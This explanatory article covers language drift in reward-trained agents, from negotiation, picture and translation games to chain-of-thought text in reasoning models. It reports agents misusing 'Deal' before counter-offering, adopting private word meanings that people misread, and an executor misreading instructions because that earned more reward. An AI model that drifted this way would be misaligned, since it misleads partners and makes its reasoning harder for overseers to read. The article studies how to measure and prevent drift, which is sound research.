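# Language drift under task reward: how agents lose natural language, and how to prevent it

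## Background: agents pretrained on human language, then rewarded for results

Language drift occurs when a model's language moves away from the human language it first learned, during further training for some other aim. Researchers first studied it in pairs of neural networks, usually called agents, that exchange messages in English to complete a task, such as dividing a pile of goods or picking the right picture. The agents first learn English from text that people wrote. Further training then rewards them only for completing the task, and as this training continues, their English tends to change, sometimes until nobody can understand it.

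Most of the classic experiments appeared between 2017 and 2021. They used recurrent networks, tiny by 2026 standards, which process a sentence one word at a time and carry a summary of it forward. Researchers have returned to the question because current reasoning models are trained in much the same way. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) links the odd prose in those models' working notes to the drift in the older games.

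### Imitation first, then reward

These agents are trained in two stages. In the first, a network learns to imitate human text. It receives the opening words of a sentence written by a person and assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training adjusts its weights to make the word the person used more probable. In the second stage, the network writes its own text, and a numerical reward scores the result of that text. Training then makes behaviour that led to high rewards more probable. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) already described this sequence as "a standard pipeline" for building goal-driven dialogue agents.

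The second stage exists because imitation alone produces fluent text that serves the goal badly. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained networks to imitate people haggling. The networks produced good English but compromised too readily. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) distinguish "how" to say something, which a network can learn from general text, from "what" to say in a given situation, which it has to learn from the task. They measured the difference with human players, one of whom guided the other to one of two similar pictures using only ready-made captions. When the caption was chosen at random from those that fitted the target, the listener picked the right picture 81% of the time. When the speaker could see both pictures and choose the caption, the listener was right 97% of the time. The samples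 were small (50 rounds per condition), but every caption was human English about the right picture, so the improvement came only from the speaker's choice of caption.

During the reward stage, a second network usually plays the human's part, so only another network receives the agent's messages. People could in principle fill this role, but Lu and colleagues point out that this soon requires too many conversations and makes results hard to reproduce.

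### Log-likelihood and KL divergence

The log-likelihood of a word is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives it, and the log-likelihood of a sentence is the sum over its words. A sentence's log-likelihood is zero if the model gave every word a probability of 1, and more negative the less probable the sentence was under the model. Training by imitation means raising the log-likelihood of human sentences.

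Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q over the next word w,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) ln [P(w) / Q(w)].

It is zero when the two agree on every word. Suppose a bargaining agent has written "I want the", and only three words can follow:

| Next word | Before reward training (P) | After reward training (Q) |
|---|---|---|
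| book | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| hat | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| ball | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The log-likelihood of "hat" has fallen from ln 0.25 = −1.39 to ln 0.01 = −4.61. Over the whole distribution, KL(P‖Q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.98) + 2 × 0.25 ln(0.25/0.01) ≈ 1.27, and KL(Q‖P) is about 0.60.

The direction of the KL divergence matters. KL(P‖Q) becomes large when the new model almost never uses words that the old one used often, while KL(Q‖P) becomes large when the new model often uses words that the old one almost never used. In this example, an agent that only ever wrote "book" would have an infinite KL(P‖Q) but a KL(Q‖P) of just 0.69. Sullivan and Koller define language drift in the first direction, from human language to the model, averaged over prompts. Researchers usually compute training penalties in the second direction, as Havrylov and Titov (2017) did in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* when they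 compared their agent's messages with a model of ordinary English. Such a penalty can therefore be small even when drift is large by Sullivan and Koller's definition.

### Sender, receiver, message and reward

Lu and colleagues give the simplest formal version of the games. The sender sees an observation *o*, such as a picture or a French sentence, and turns it into a message *m* = *s*(*o*), a sequence of words from a fixed vocabulary. The receiver gets the message and takes an action *a* = *r*(*m*). Both agents then get the same reward, *R*(*o*, *a*), which depends on the message only through the receiver's action.

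Much of this research starts with agents that have no language and have to invent a code. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) used a world of 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four styles and four shapes. One agent held an object, and the other had to name two of its attributes, such as colour and shape, after two rounds of questions and answers. Each question or answer was a single symbol that had no meaning at the outset. Both agents received +1 for a correct pair and −10 otherwise.

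The agents reached perfect accuracy on the training objects in every version of the game. But when each had 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and used pairs of symbols as serial numbers for whole objects. For example, 14 then 31 stood for a filled red triangle, and so did 40 then 1. On objects with new combinations of attributes, the agents got both attributes right only 25.6% of the time. Cutting the vocabulary to three question symbols and twelve answer symbols, to match the three attributes and their twelve values, raised this to 38.5% but still gave no readable code. A regular code, in which the same answer to the colour question always meant blue, appeared only after the researchers cut the answers to four symbols and erased the answering agent's memory between rounds. Accuracy on new objects then rose to 74.4%.

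Many different codes can therefore earn the same task reward, and in this experiment human-like structure came from the restrictions. The experiment did not test agents that already know English when the reward begins. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, call them *tabula inscripta* agents, meaning written slates as opposed to blank ones. These are the agents that can drift, and their problem is to keep the language they already have.

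### Three games

Much of the evidence on drift comes from three games. The oldest is a negotiation game from Lewis and colleagues, in which two agents talk to divide a pool of five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each agent has a private set of values, under which the whole pool is worth 10 points. Every type of item is worth something to at least one agent, and some are worth something to both, so they cannot both score 10. Suppose the pool has one book, two hats and three balls, which the first agent values at 4, 3 and 0 points each and the second at 1, 0 and 3. The hats should go to the first agent and the balls to the second, which leaves only the book to bargain over. When one agent signals that they have a deal, both independently output the division they think they agreed on. If the two outputs conflict, both score zero. They may also end the negotiation without a deal after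 ten turns, in which case both score zero. The imitation stage used 5,808 dialogues between people recruited online.

This game differs from the formal scheme in two ways. The agents take turns as sender and receiver, and each earns the value of its own share. Both benefit from reaching some deal, but their interests conflict over which one.

In the picture game of Lazaridou and colleagues, the sender and the receiver both see two images, but only the sender knows which is the target. The sender writes a description and the receiver picks an image. Both get +1 if the pick is right and −1 if it is wrong. The images are cartoon scenes from a collection of 10,000, with about six human captions each. The sender first learns to caption single images, which teaches it what people write about a scene but not how to distinguish that scene from the other image. For example, "Jenny is scared of the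 bear" is a good caption, but it doesn't help the receiver choose if both images show Jenny and a bear. The receiver is also a trained network, which keeps learning alongside the sender in some runs and stays fixed in others.

Lee and colleagues built a translation game. The sender gets a French sentence and writes an English one, and the receiver translates the English into German. The reward is the log-likelihood that the receiver gives to the correct German sentence, so the sender does well when its English makes that sentence easy to predict. Each agent first learns its translation direction from translated talks, and the two then play the game on image captions that exist in all three languages. The basic reward doesn't use the human English captions, which serve only to check the sender's messages afterwards. The game is unusually good for studying drift because every message can be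 compared with what a person wrote in its place, which isn't possible in a negotiation.

### How a reward changes the sender's words

Neural networks learn by gradients. Training calculates how a small change in each weight would change the final error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. This calculation runs directly from the receiver's action back through the receiver's weights. It can't continue through the message to the sender's weights, because the sender samples each word at random from its probabilities, and there is nothing in between one word and another, such as "hat" and "book".

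One way round the break is the policy gradient, in the form of an algorithm from 1992 called REINFORCE. The sender writes a message, the game ends, and the reward arrives. Training then raises the probability of the words in that message if the reward beat a baseline, such as the average reward so far, and lowers it if the reward fell short:

change in weights ∝ (R − b) × gradient of ln p(m | o),

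where R is the reward, b the baseline and p(m | o) the probability the sender gave to its message. If an agent earns 7 points in a negotiation where it has been averaging 5, everything it wrote becomes somewhat more likely, the clever offer and the stray filler word alike. (Lewis and colleagues weighted later words more heavily, but they too worked from the one final score.)

REINFORCE estimates the gradient without access to the receiver's internals. Its estimates point in the right direction on average, but they are very noisy. Havrylov and Titov allowed messages of up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000, or about 10^56 possible messages, and training can sample only a tiny fraction of them.

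The alternative is the Gumbel straight-through estimator, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, set out. It has three steps:

1. Add a random number from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to the log-probability of every word. The word with the highest total is then an exact random draw from the sender's probabilities.
2. Compute a soft version of the same choice, in which each word gets a share and the shares add up to one: perhaps 0.9 for "hat", 0.07 for "book" and crumbs for the rest. A temperature setting controls how nearly the top word takes everything.
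3. Send the receiver the single winning word. When the gradient comes back, treat the soft shares as though they had been the message.

The third step computes the gradient as if the sender had sent a soft blend of words, although the receiver gets real words. This gives the sender a signal about each word and its alternatives. If agents send the soft blends themselves, they can pack extra information into the proportions. Havrylov and Titov found that the success of agents trained this way fell by up to 20% once they had to use whole words. The drawback of the third step is bias, because the gradient is for a message that nobody sent. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) reports that a trade-off remains, with a low temperature reducing the bias but increasing the noise.

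In Havrylov and Titov's picture game, where the agents started without a language, REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates to converge as the straight-through estimator. It did better only when messages were one symbol long. However, the straight-through estimator requires that error gradients can flow through the receiver. The translation game meets this requirement and has been used to test both methods. Lee and colleagues trained the sender with REINFORCE, and Lu and colleagues used the straight-through estimator.

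### The same recipe in reasoning models

A chain of thought is the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer, and here too the reward is for the result, not the text leading up to it. The training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced by *Tulu 3* (2024). A model already pretrained on human text works through problems whose answers a program can check. In *Tulu 3*, a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one nothing, less a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model rewarded for correct final answers and for placing its reasoning between designated tags, with no constraint on the reasoning itself. Its training algorithm, a descendant of REINFORCE, sampled 16 attempts at each question and used their average score as the baseline. In the terms of the older games,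 the question is the observation, the chain of thought is the message and the answer is the action. Sullivan and Koller write the expected reward as a sum over all the chains the model might produce, where each chain contributes only through the probability that the correct answer follows it. The main difference from the games is that the sender and receiver are now the same network, which reads what it has just written.

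## Recognising and measuring drift

Language drift first appeared in the negotiation game. When Lewis and colleagues let two copies of their imitation-trained agent negotiate and updated both, the dialogue diverged from human language. They therefore froze the second agent and trained only the first, with one imitation update on human dialogues after every four reward updates.

With these precautions, the rewarded agent did much better against the partner it had trained with. The table gives average points out of 10, including failed negotiations. The planning agent also simulates how the dialogue might continue after each of ten candidate messages, and sends the message with the best expected result.

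| Agent | Against the imitation agent | Against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 (partner 5.5) | 4.7 (partner 5.8) | 76.5% |
| Rewarded | 7.1 (partner 4.2) | 4.3 (partner 5.0) | 67.3% |
| Rewarded, with planning | 8.3 (partner 4.2) | 4.6 (partner 4.2) | 57.2% |

Against people, the rewarded agent's average score fell slightly. When it reached a deal, it scored a little higher than the imitation agent (6.4 points versus 6.2), but it reached fewer deals. The rewarded agents tended to repeat the same demand in new words. This worked on the imitation agent, but people often walked away, even though that left them with nothing.

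The agent's English changed only a little. Lewis and colleagues measured the agent's perplexity on human messages, which is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per word. Lower perplexity means the agent predicts human text better. It rose from 5.47 to 5.86, so the typical probability the agent gave to a human word fell by about 7%. They caution that the rise may reflect different decisions about what to say rather than worse English.

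The runs in which both agents learned became famous in 2017, when newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the agents down because they had invented a secret language. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, corrects this story and interviews Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers. The researchers adjusted the training because they wanted agents that could negotiate with people, and the research continued. The original paper is consistent with this account because it presents the frozen partner as an ordinary training choice.

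Kahn gives "i i can i i i everything else" as a sample of the agents' shorthand and translates it as "I'll have three, and you have everything else". The translation is plausible, but the paper contains no analysis of such messages. One example isn't enough to tell whether the agents used a consistent code, or which part of their English had changed.

### Three kinds of drift

Lu and colleagues distinguish structural, semantic and functional drift. Structural drift is the loss of grammar and fluency. Their example is an agent that asks "is cat?" where it once asked "is it a cat?". In the picture game, Lazaridou and colleagues trained a sender on captions and then rewarded it without any protection against drift. It wrote "it is camping camping" and went on repeating the last word.

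In semantic drift, a word or sentence takes on a meaning other than its ordinary one. Lee and colleagues found that one sender in the translation game wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human English had "child". The receiver correctly translated "punk" as *Kind*, the German for "child". Nothing in the training data connected "punk" with children, so the agents must have learned this meaning during reward training. Lu and colleagues saw a similar substitution in a toy game where each property of an object has exactly one correct word. The correct word for one property was at first the sender's most probable choice, but another word gradually replaced it.

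Functional drift is a mismatch between what an utterance leads a listener to expect and what the agent then does. Some of Lewis and colleagues' agents opened a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated their human partners. In the human dialogues, these phrases usually came near the end, and the other side rarely kept bargaining after them. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned to use the phrases to get their offers accepted.

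Lazaridou and colleagues describe a closely related problem, pragmatic drift, in which the speaker relies on an interpretation of the message that differs from a human's. To isolate it, they built a speaker that could only choose among captions people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. When the reward trained only this choice, human listeners picked the right picture 92% of the time and the trained listener 88%. When the reward could also change how both agents processed images, the trained listener's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%.

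In one case the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess, but the trained listener chose correctly. The two agents had apparently agreed on an extra meaning, perhaps a yellow hat or a difference in brightness. However, human accuracy fell by only four points, which is just under two standard errors if this test used 400 judgements per speaker, as the main comparison did. The widening gap between the two listeners is stronger evidence.

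Messages often show several kinds of drift at once. For "a child sitting on a rock formation", the sender that habitually used "punk" wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken". Here "punk" has a new meaning, "sitting" and "on" are repeated, and the sentence is unfinished.

### What the measures catch and miss

The usual language score in the translation game is BLEU. For each length from one to four words, it measures the proportion of a message's word sequences that also occur in a human translation of the same sentence. It combines the four proportions into a score from 0 to 100, and lowers the score if the message is too short. BLEU responds to both structural and semantic drift but can't separate them. A good paraphrase also loses points, while a single wrong noun such as "punk" lowers the score only slightly. BLEU needs a human reference for every message.

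Lazaridou and colleagues used a simpler measure related to BLEU, the share of a message's words that appear in human captions of the picture. For the unprotected sender, this share fell from 0.73 to 0.33, and the share of matching three-word sequences fell from 0.30 to zero. Although crude, single-word overlap significantly predicted whether people would pick the right picture for six of the nine speakers tested, while likelihood under a language model did so for three.

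A separate language model trained on human text can score the agent's messages without reference texts. A rise in the messages' negative log-likelihood (NLL) suggests structural drift, but NLL doesn't measure whether a message conveys the intended meaning. Lee and colleagues give the example of a sender that has to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion" and instead writes a fluent sentence about democracy.

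NLL can also improve while the agent drifts. In the earlier bargaining example, let the probabilities before reward training stand for human usage. People then write "book" half the time, and the rewarded agent 98% of the time. Under a perfect model of human usage, the agent's words have an average NLL of

0.98 × 0.69 + 0.02 × 1.39 = 0.71.

People's own words average 1.04, so the agent scores as more natural than they do, simply because it nearly always chooses the commonest word.

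The reverse calculation exposes this. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, fed human translations to the trained sender and measured how improbable it found them. They call this RealNLL. In the bargaining example it is

0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 4.61 = 2.31,

compared with 1.04 for an agent that matches human usage. RealNLL equals the entropy of human text plus KL(human‖agent). The entropy doesn't change during training, so any rise in RealNLL is a rise in KL divergence from human language to the agent. Lewis and colleagues' perplexity is the same kind of measure on a different scale.

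The two likelihoods can disagree in practice as well. Across their two papers, Lu and colleagues found that seeded iterated learning scored better than a rival remedy on NLL but worse on RealNLL. RealNLL is calculated on sentences that people wrote, so it can miss drift in a sender that gives those sentences a reasonable probability but still writes strange messages. RealNLL can also rise when the agent has changed only its bargaining strategy.

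Researchers measure semantic drift by comparing a message with the picture it describes. Lu and colleagues gave a separately trained network each message and 20 pictures, and counted how often the network ranked the right picture first. The rate was 21.9% before reward training, and chance is 5%, so this version of the test had a narrow range. A garbled message can also score well if it contains the right keywords, and the test can't check anything the picture doesn't show.

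Lazaridou and colleagues instead measured the log-likelihood of the message under a captioning model given the target picture. For the unprotected sender, it fell from −7.72 to −279.55, but the log-likelihood under an ordinary language model also fell, from −8.63 to −442. A string of repeated words is an improbable caption for any picture, so a low score on this measure indicates semantic drift only if the message is still fluent. Both totals also become more negative as messages get longer, so averages per word are easier to compare.

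Measuring functional drift requires a partner who didn't train with the sender. On the harder pairs of pictures, Lazaridou and colleagues' captioning model did about equally well with its trained listener (77%) and with people (78%). After reward training without protection against drift, it scored 82% with the listener and 62% with people. Agents that had started without any language reached 98% with each other but 50% with people, which is no better than guessing.

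Testing with people is slow, and a frozen listener trained on human captions is a cheaper substitute. With the unprotected sender, it picked the right picture 63% of the time, close to the 62% for people, and across the speakers its accuracy significantly predicted people's. For one of the protected speakers, however, it overestimated people's accuracy by eight points. A poor result with people can also have several causes. In the picture game the unprotected sender's English was garbled, while in the negotiation game people understood the agent but refused its terms. The gap between partners is therefore evidence of functional drift only when the other measures show no problems.

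### The translation game without a remedy

Lee et al. and Lu et al. both ran the translation game with nothing in the reward to preserve English. The table gives their BLEU scores before and after reward training for German (the task score) and English (the language score).

| Run | German | English |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, capped message length | 16.30 → 24.51 | 27.18 → 12.38 |
| Lu and colleagues, no tight cap | 15.68 → 27.11 | 29.39 → 14.5 |
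| Lu and colleagues, capped message length | 15.68 → 26.94 | 29.39 → 23.41 |

For the run without a tight cap, the main text of Lu and colleagues' paper reports that German gained 11.32 points and English lost 10.2. The table instead uses figures from their appendix, which reports each run at its best German score and implies an English loss of 14.9 points. Both sets of figures show the same pattern.

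All three runs looked steadily successful by the German score alone. The receiver keeps learning, so it can adapt to whatever the sender writes. For a picture that a person captioned "an old man wearing a black jacket is looking on the table", one of Lee and colleagues' senders wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table". The message doesn't contain the word "man", yet the receiver produced a fluent German sentence about an older man looking at the table, and its only mistake was to give him a black shirt instead of a black jacket.

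Lee and colleagues also froze the sender, so its English couldn't change, and trained only the receiver. The German score reached 22.37. By that comparison, about 6 of the 8 points gained in the unprotected run required no change to the English. The last 2 came with a loss of almost 15 points in English.

Message length complicates the language score. The sender has no particular reason to end its message, and Lee and colleagues saw it repeat the same word over and over. BLEU falls as a message gets longer, because it measures the proportion of the message that matches the reference. Suppose a sender reproduces the 12-word caption about the old man perfectly and then writes "table" 12 times. Now only 12 of 24 single words match, along with 11 of 23 pairs, 10 of 22 triples and 9 of 21 four-word sequences. BLEU is the geometric mean of these proportions, so it drops from 100 to about 46, even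 though the message still contains the whole caption.

Lee and colleagues therefore limited each English message to the length of the French sentence, so that a fall in BLEU would have to come from the words themselves. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, a length limit raised the final English BLEU score by almost 9 points and hardly affected the German score. Some of that gain comes from how BLEU is calculated, but the limit may also have changed what the sender learned, because image retrieval fell to 9.7% without the limit and only to 18.9% with it. Judged by BLEU alone, the run with the limit looks only mildly damaged, but its NLL roughly doubled, from 2.49 to 5.04, almost as large a rise as in the run without the limit, which reached 5.33.

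Counting the different words in each message also reveals drift. Before reward training, Lee and colleagues' sender used about 12 different words or word pieces in a message of roughly 14. Afterwards it used about 9 in a message of similar length. Its vocabulary across all the captions grew from 2,867 to 3,197, so its language would have seemed richer if judged by vocabulary size alone.

People agreed with the automatic scores. Lu and colleagues asked 22 participants to choose between pairs of English translations. Participants preferred the original sender's translations to the unprotected sender's 75% of the time when they could see the French sentence and so judge the meaning, and 84% of the time when they saw only the English.

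A later replication by Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues found much less drift. In their 2022 workshop paper, *Countering Language Drift with KL Regularization*, an unprotected sender trained with REINFORCE drifted only a little and still did fairly well at the task. Their agents started with better translation scores, which they attribute to better pretraining and preprocessing. A 15-point loss may therefore not be typical. Drift still needs to be measured, because the German score rose in all of these experiments, whether or not the English had collapsed.

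Noukhovitch and colleagues also point out that the English score tests only the sender. The receiver matters more if the goal is a system that acts on what people write, such as one that books flights. They tested the receiver by giving it real English captions and scoring its German translations. Receivers generally still understood human English, even after training with an unprotected sender, so a receiver can evidently learn its partner's odd English without forgetting ordinary English.

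### A checking procedure

No single score covers all three kinds of drift, but most of these measures are cheap enough to run throughout training. A reasonable procedure combines them as follows:

1. Before reward training, set aside some task examples with messages written by people. Save a frozen copy of the receiver, obtain a language model trained on similar human text, and run every measure once as a baseline.
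2. At each checkpoint, log the task score twice, with the current receiver and with the frozen one.
3. Log average message length, the share of distinct words in each message, and NLL per word.
4. Log BLEU against the human messages, once on the full text and once on messages cut to the length of the reference.
5. Log RealNLL, the receiver's score on human messages and, if the task has pictures, image retrieval.
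6. Read a sample of messages and look for repeated substitutions. For example, list the nouns the sender uses wherever the human text has "child".
7. At a few checkpoints, test the sender with people. Lazaridou and colleagues mixed messages from several speakers in each session, so that participants couldn't get used to the habits of one.

Changes from the baseline are more informative than raw values because a frozen receiver may do badly from the start if it learned from a different kind of text. This happened with the translation agents when they moved from talks to captions.

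| Pattern while the task score rises | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| NLL rises and messages contain more repetition | Structural drift |
| NLL is steady, but image retrieval and BLEU fall | Semantic drift |
| NLL, BLEU and image retrieval are steady, but success rises only with the current receiver | Functional drift |
| BLEU falls on full messages but not on shortened ones | Mostly extra length |
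| NLL is steady or falls, but RealNLL rises | A narrower range of phrases, or a change in what the agent chooses to say |
| The receiver's score on human messages falls | The receiver is losing human English |

Structural drift can hide the other two kinds, because garbled messages also score badly on image retrieval and with unfamiliar partners. If NLL has already risen sharply, only reading the messages can show whether word meanings have changed too. Changed meanings are easier to overlook when the English is otherwise good. A sender that writes "punk" for "child" will barely change NLL or BLEU, so a list of substitutions may be the first place the change appears.

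## Why a task reward lets meanings change

Suppose that a sender and a receiver swap the meanings of "hat" and "ball". Because both agents use the new meanings, the receiver takes the same actions as before and the agents earn the same reward, but a person who reads the messages will misunderstand them.

In the notation of the sender–receiver game, the receiver's action is *r*(*s*(*o*)). Let π be the swap and π⁻¹ the operation that undoes it. The new sender writes π(*s*(*o*)) and the new receiver undoes the swap before it acts, so the action is

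*r*(π⁻¹(π(*s*(*o*)))) = *r*(*s*(*o*)).

For every observation, the reward stays the same under any one-to-one relabelling of the words that the sender and receiver both adopt, so nothing in the reward favours the human meanings. *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) uses a game in which objects have six properties with ten possible values each, and the sender has 60 words, one for each value. There are about 8 × 10^81 ways to assign the words to the values. All of them are equally regular and can earn full reward, but only one is the language the researchers want.

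The same problem occurs in games without language. In the card game Hanabi, one team might use "blue" to mean "play" while another uses "red". Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Expected Return Symmetries* that training can end in either convention unless something else favors one, such as the agents' starting weights or an additional reward. Each team does well on its own, but players from different teams misread each other.

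*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al., 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each pick one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pick the same one. Matching on any of nine levers earns 1.0, and matching on the tenth earns 0.9. Strangers who choose at random among the nine earn 0.11 on average, so they should both pick the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out. Players who train together can settle on any of the nine and earn 1.0. Pretraining is supposed to make English stand out in the same way for language agents, but whether it does depends on how the two agents start.

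### A game with two messages

*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) analyzes this in a very small game. The sender, which the paper calls the instructor, sees a triangle or a square with equal probability and sends "push red" or "push blue". The receiver, or executor, then presses a red or a blue button. Both earn 1 if the button is red for a triangle or blue for a square, and 0 otherwise.

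Each agent has a single parameter, which is a probability. The instructor sends the right message for the shape, in its ordinary English sense, with probability θ_I. The executor presses the button that the message names with probability θ_E. The executor uses the human meaning if θ_E is above ½, and semantic drift has occurred if training lowers θ_E from above ½ to below ½.

The agents can succeed in two ways. Either the instructor sends the right message and the executor obeys it, or the instructor sends the wrong message and the executor presses the wrong button for that message. The expected reward is therefore

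J = θ_I θ_E + (1 − θ_I)(1 − θ_E).

It reaches its maximum of 1 when both parameters are 1, and also when both are 0. Its slopes are

∂J/∂θ_I = 2(θ_E − ½) and ∂J/∂θ_E = 2(θ_I − ½).

The direction in which each agent moves depends only on the other. An executor with the right meaning will move away from it for as long as θ_I is below ½. (The appendix by Jacob and colleagues gives half this reward, and so slopes without the factor of 2. A constant factor changes only how quickly training gets to its end point, so the rest of this derivation uses their simpler slopes.)

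If training takes very small steps, the parameters change at the rates

dθ_I/dt = θ_E − ½ and dθ_E/dt = θ_I − ½.

Adding the two equations shows that θ_I + θ_E − 1 changes at a rate equal to itself, so the sum θ_I + θ_E keeps rising if it starts above 1 and keeps falling if it starts below 1. Subtracting the equations shows that the difference between the parameters shrinks, so they end up either both at 1 or both at 0. The meaning ends up reversed whenever θ_I + θ_E starts below 1, which is Proposition 1 of the paper.

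Suppose the executor starts with the human meaning, at θ_E = 0.7, and the instructor usually sends the wrong message, at θ_I = 0.2. Then θ_I + θ_E = 0.9, and the expected reward is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38.

| Training time | θ_I | θ_E | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.61 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 2.25 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
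| 2.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

At first the instructor moves towards ordinary English, because the executor still tends to obey. But the executor changes faster, because the instructor's probability is further from ½ than the executor's. By time 0.80 the executor presses buttons at random. After that, each agent pushes the other towards the reversed meaning, and the reward keeps rising, as it has from the start.

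If the instructor had started slightly better, at θ_I = 0.4, the sum would have been 1.1 and both agents would have ended with the human meaning. The original starting point would also lead to the human meaning if the instructor learned more than 2.25 times as fast as the executor, because the instructor would adapt to the executor before the executor had changed much.

### What pushes agents away from English

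The symmetry permits drift but doesn't cause it. If both agents start close to the human meanings, either one would lose reward by changing its meanings alone. At least four pressures can still move them away from the human meanings.

One reason meanings change is that the agents are poorly matched at the start. In Lu and colleagues' translation game, the receiver scored 20.12 BLEU when translating human-written English captions into German, but only 15.7 when translating the sender's English. Part of the problem is that the agents were first trained on talks and then had to translate captions. Lee and colleagues' sender scored 34.05 BLEU on talks and 27.18 on captions, although scores on different texts are only roughly comparable. When a sender consistently chooses the wrong English word, the receiver can raise the reward by learning what the sender uses that word to mean. The use of "punk"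 for "child" may have started this way.

A large vocabulary makes it easier for meanings to change. In the two-message game, the agents can give a message a new meaning only by dropping its old one. Lee and colleagues' agents had a vocabulary of about 20,000 words and word pieces, and before reward training the sender used only a small part of it for the captions. The agents could give an unused word a new meaning without changing what any other word meant.

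Agents also drift because they forget. A network stores its English and its skill at the task in the same weights, and the task reward does nothing to preserve the English. Lowe and colleagues alternated between training on human captions and training on the task reward in a game where the listener had to pick one of ten images. After most rounds of reward training, the listener did worse with human English, even though the game can be solved using human English. It recovered in the next round of caption training.

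Lu and colleagues' results also suggest that agents can drift even after a good start. They trained translation agents with seeded iterated learning, their remedy for drift, then switched to the task reward alone after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps. The English score soon fell sharply, while the German score kept rising.

Some of what the agents learn about each other is also useless outside the training examples. *Emergent Communication*, a 2022 paper on agents that start without a language, splits the training loss into a part that reflects how much information the messages carry and a part that reflects how well the agents have adapted to each other. The adaptation loss kept falling on training examples but eventually rose on new ones. However, giving adaptation less weight made the agents generalise worse, so suppressing it is not a good solution.

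The reward also doesn't penalize length or repetition. Even a string of repeated words doesn't harm the receiver, which learns when to stop from the correct German sentences. Words that contribute little to the German translation can also disappear. When the human English contained "to", Lee and colleagues' unprotected sender produced it 22% of the time, compared with 62% for their best-protected sender. For nouns, the figures were much closer, at 38% and 43%. The reward seems to have preserved nouns far better than grammar. Lee and colleagues also gave the sender a bonus for varied word choices to encourage exploration, which may have contributed to its odd vocabulary.

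Finally, in some tasks agents can earn more reward by misreading an instruction. Jacob and colleagues trained two agents, an instructor and an executor, to play MiniRTS, a strategy game in which a player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's base. The instructor chooses from 500 common instructions written by people, and the executor turns the choice into orders for each unit. The instructions are always good English, so only their meanings can drift. Both agents first imitated human players. They then trained together on a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss or a draw, and their win rate against scripted opponents rose from 30.3% to 65.7%.

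After this training, the executor often built a different unit from the one the instruction named. Its probabilities of building the wrong unit, summed over unit types, came to 2.98, whereas always building the named unit would give 0. The comparison has no figure for the executor before reward training, so some of these errors may come from the imitation stage.

The errors were uneven, and Jacob and colleagues suggest that the game itself put particular pressure on the word "swordman". Spearmen are slightly stronger overall, so an executor that accidentally reads "swordman" as "spearman" wins more often, and training reinforces the mistake. The instructor could ask for spearmen instead, but it gains nothing by choosing the accurate word if the executor builds spearmen in response to either. Unlike the symmetry, this pressure arises because the human meaning earns less reward than the misreading.

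### How far the small model applies to large networks

The two-message model shows that a rising reward can reverse a meaning that one agent initially had right, but it isn't a good basis for calculating when a large network will drift. Jacob and colleagues point out that their agents are the simplest possible and that using a single parameter assumes that different messages should lead to different actions. If "push red" reverses, "push blue" must reverse too. A real network can change one word and leave another alone, or use two words for the same thing.

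Networks usually compute probabilities with a function that flattens out near 0 and 1, which makes a confident agent slow to change. With such a function, the threshold in the two-message game is still a sum of 1, provided that both agents learn at the same speed. But this calculation uses exact slopes, whereas real training estimates them from noisy samples, so chance could decide the outcome near the threshold.

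The most serious gap concerns agents that start out using language well. In the model, a meaning can't reverse if both parameters start above ½. Yet Lu and colleagues' agents drifted after the remedy had kept their English close to its original quality for a time. The model could explain this if the agents still disagreed about many individual words, but forgetting, which the model doesn't include, is at least as plausible an explanation.

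In a large pretrained model, common words start with firm meanings that should be hard to reverse, while rare words and unfamiliar tasks leave more room for change. Noukhovitch and colleagues saw less drift in better-pretrained translation agents, which fits this prediction, although the agents' training also differed in other ways. Sullivan and Koller likewise found that reward training led to more drift than imitation only when the task was new to the model. They also cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

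### Features that predict drift

The following features of a training set-up make drift more likely. They run roughly from the best supported to the least.

- **The reward changes the weights that produce the wording.** In the picture game, Lazaridou and colleagues found the worst structural drift when the reward updated the captioning model directly. Senders that left this model fixed and only chose among its captions scored best on meaning, though partly by construction, because the same model supplied the score.
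- **Reward training includes no human text.** The risk is greater if the task also uses different material from the pretraining text.
- **Extra words are free.** A length limit slowed the drift in the translation game but didn't stop it.
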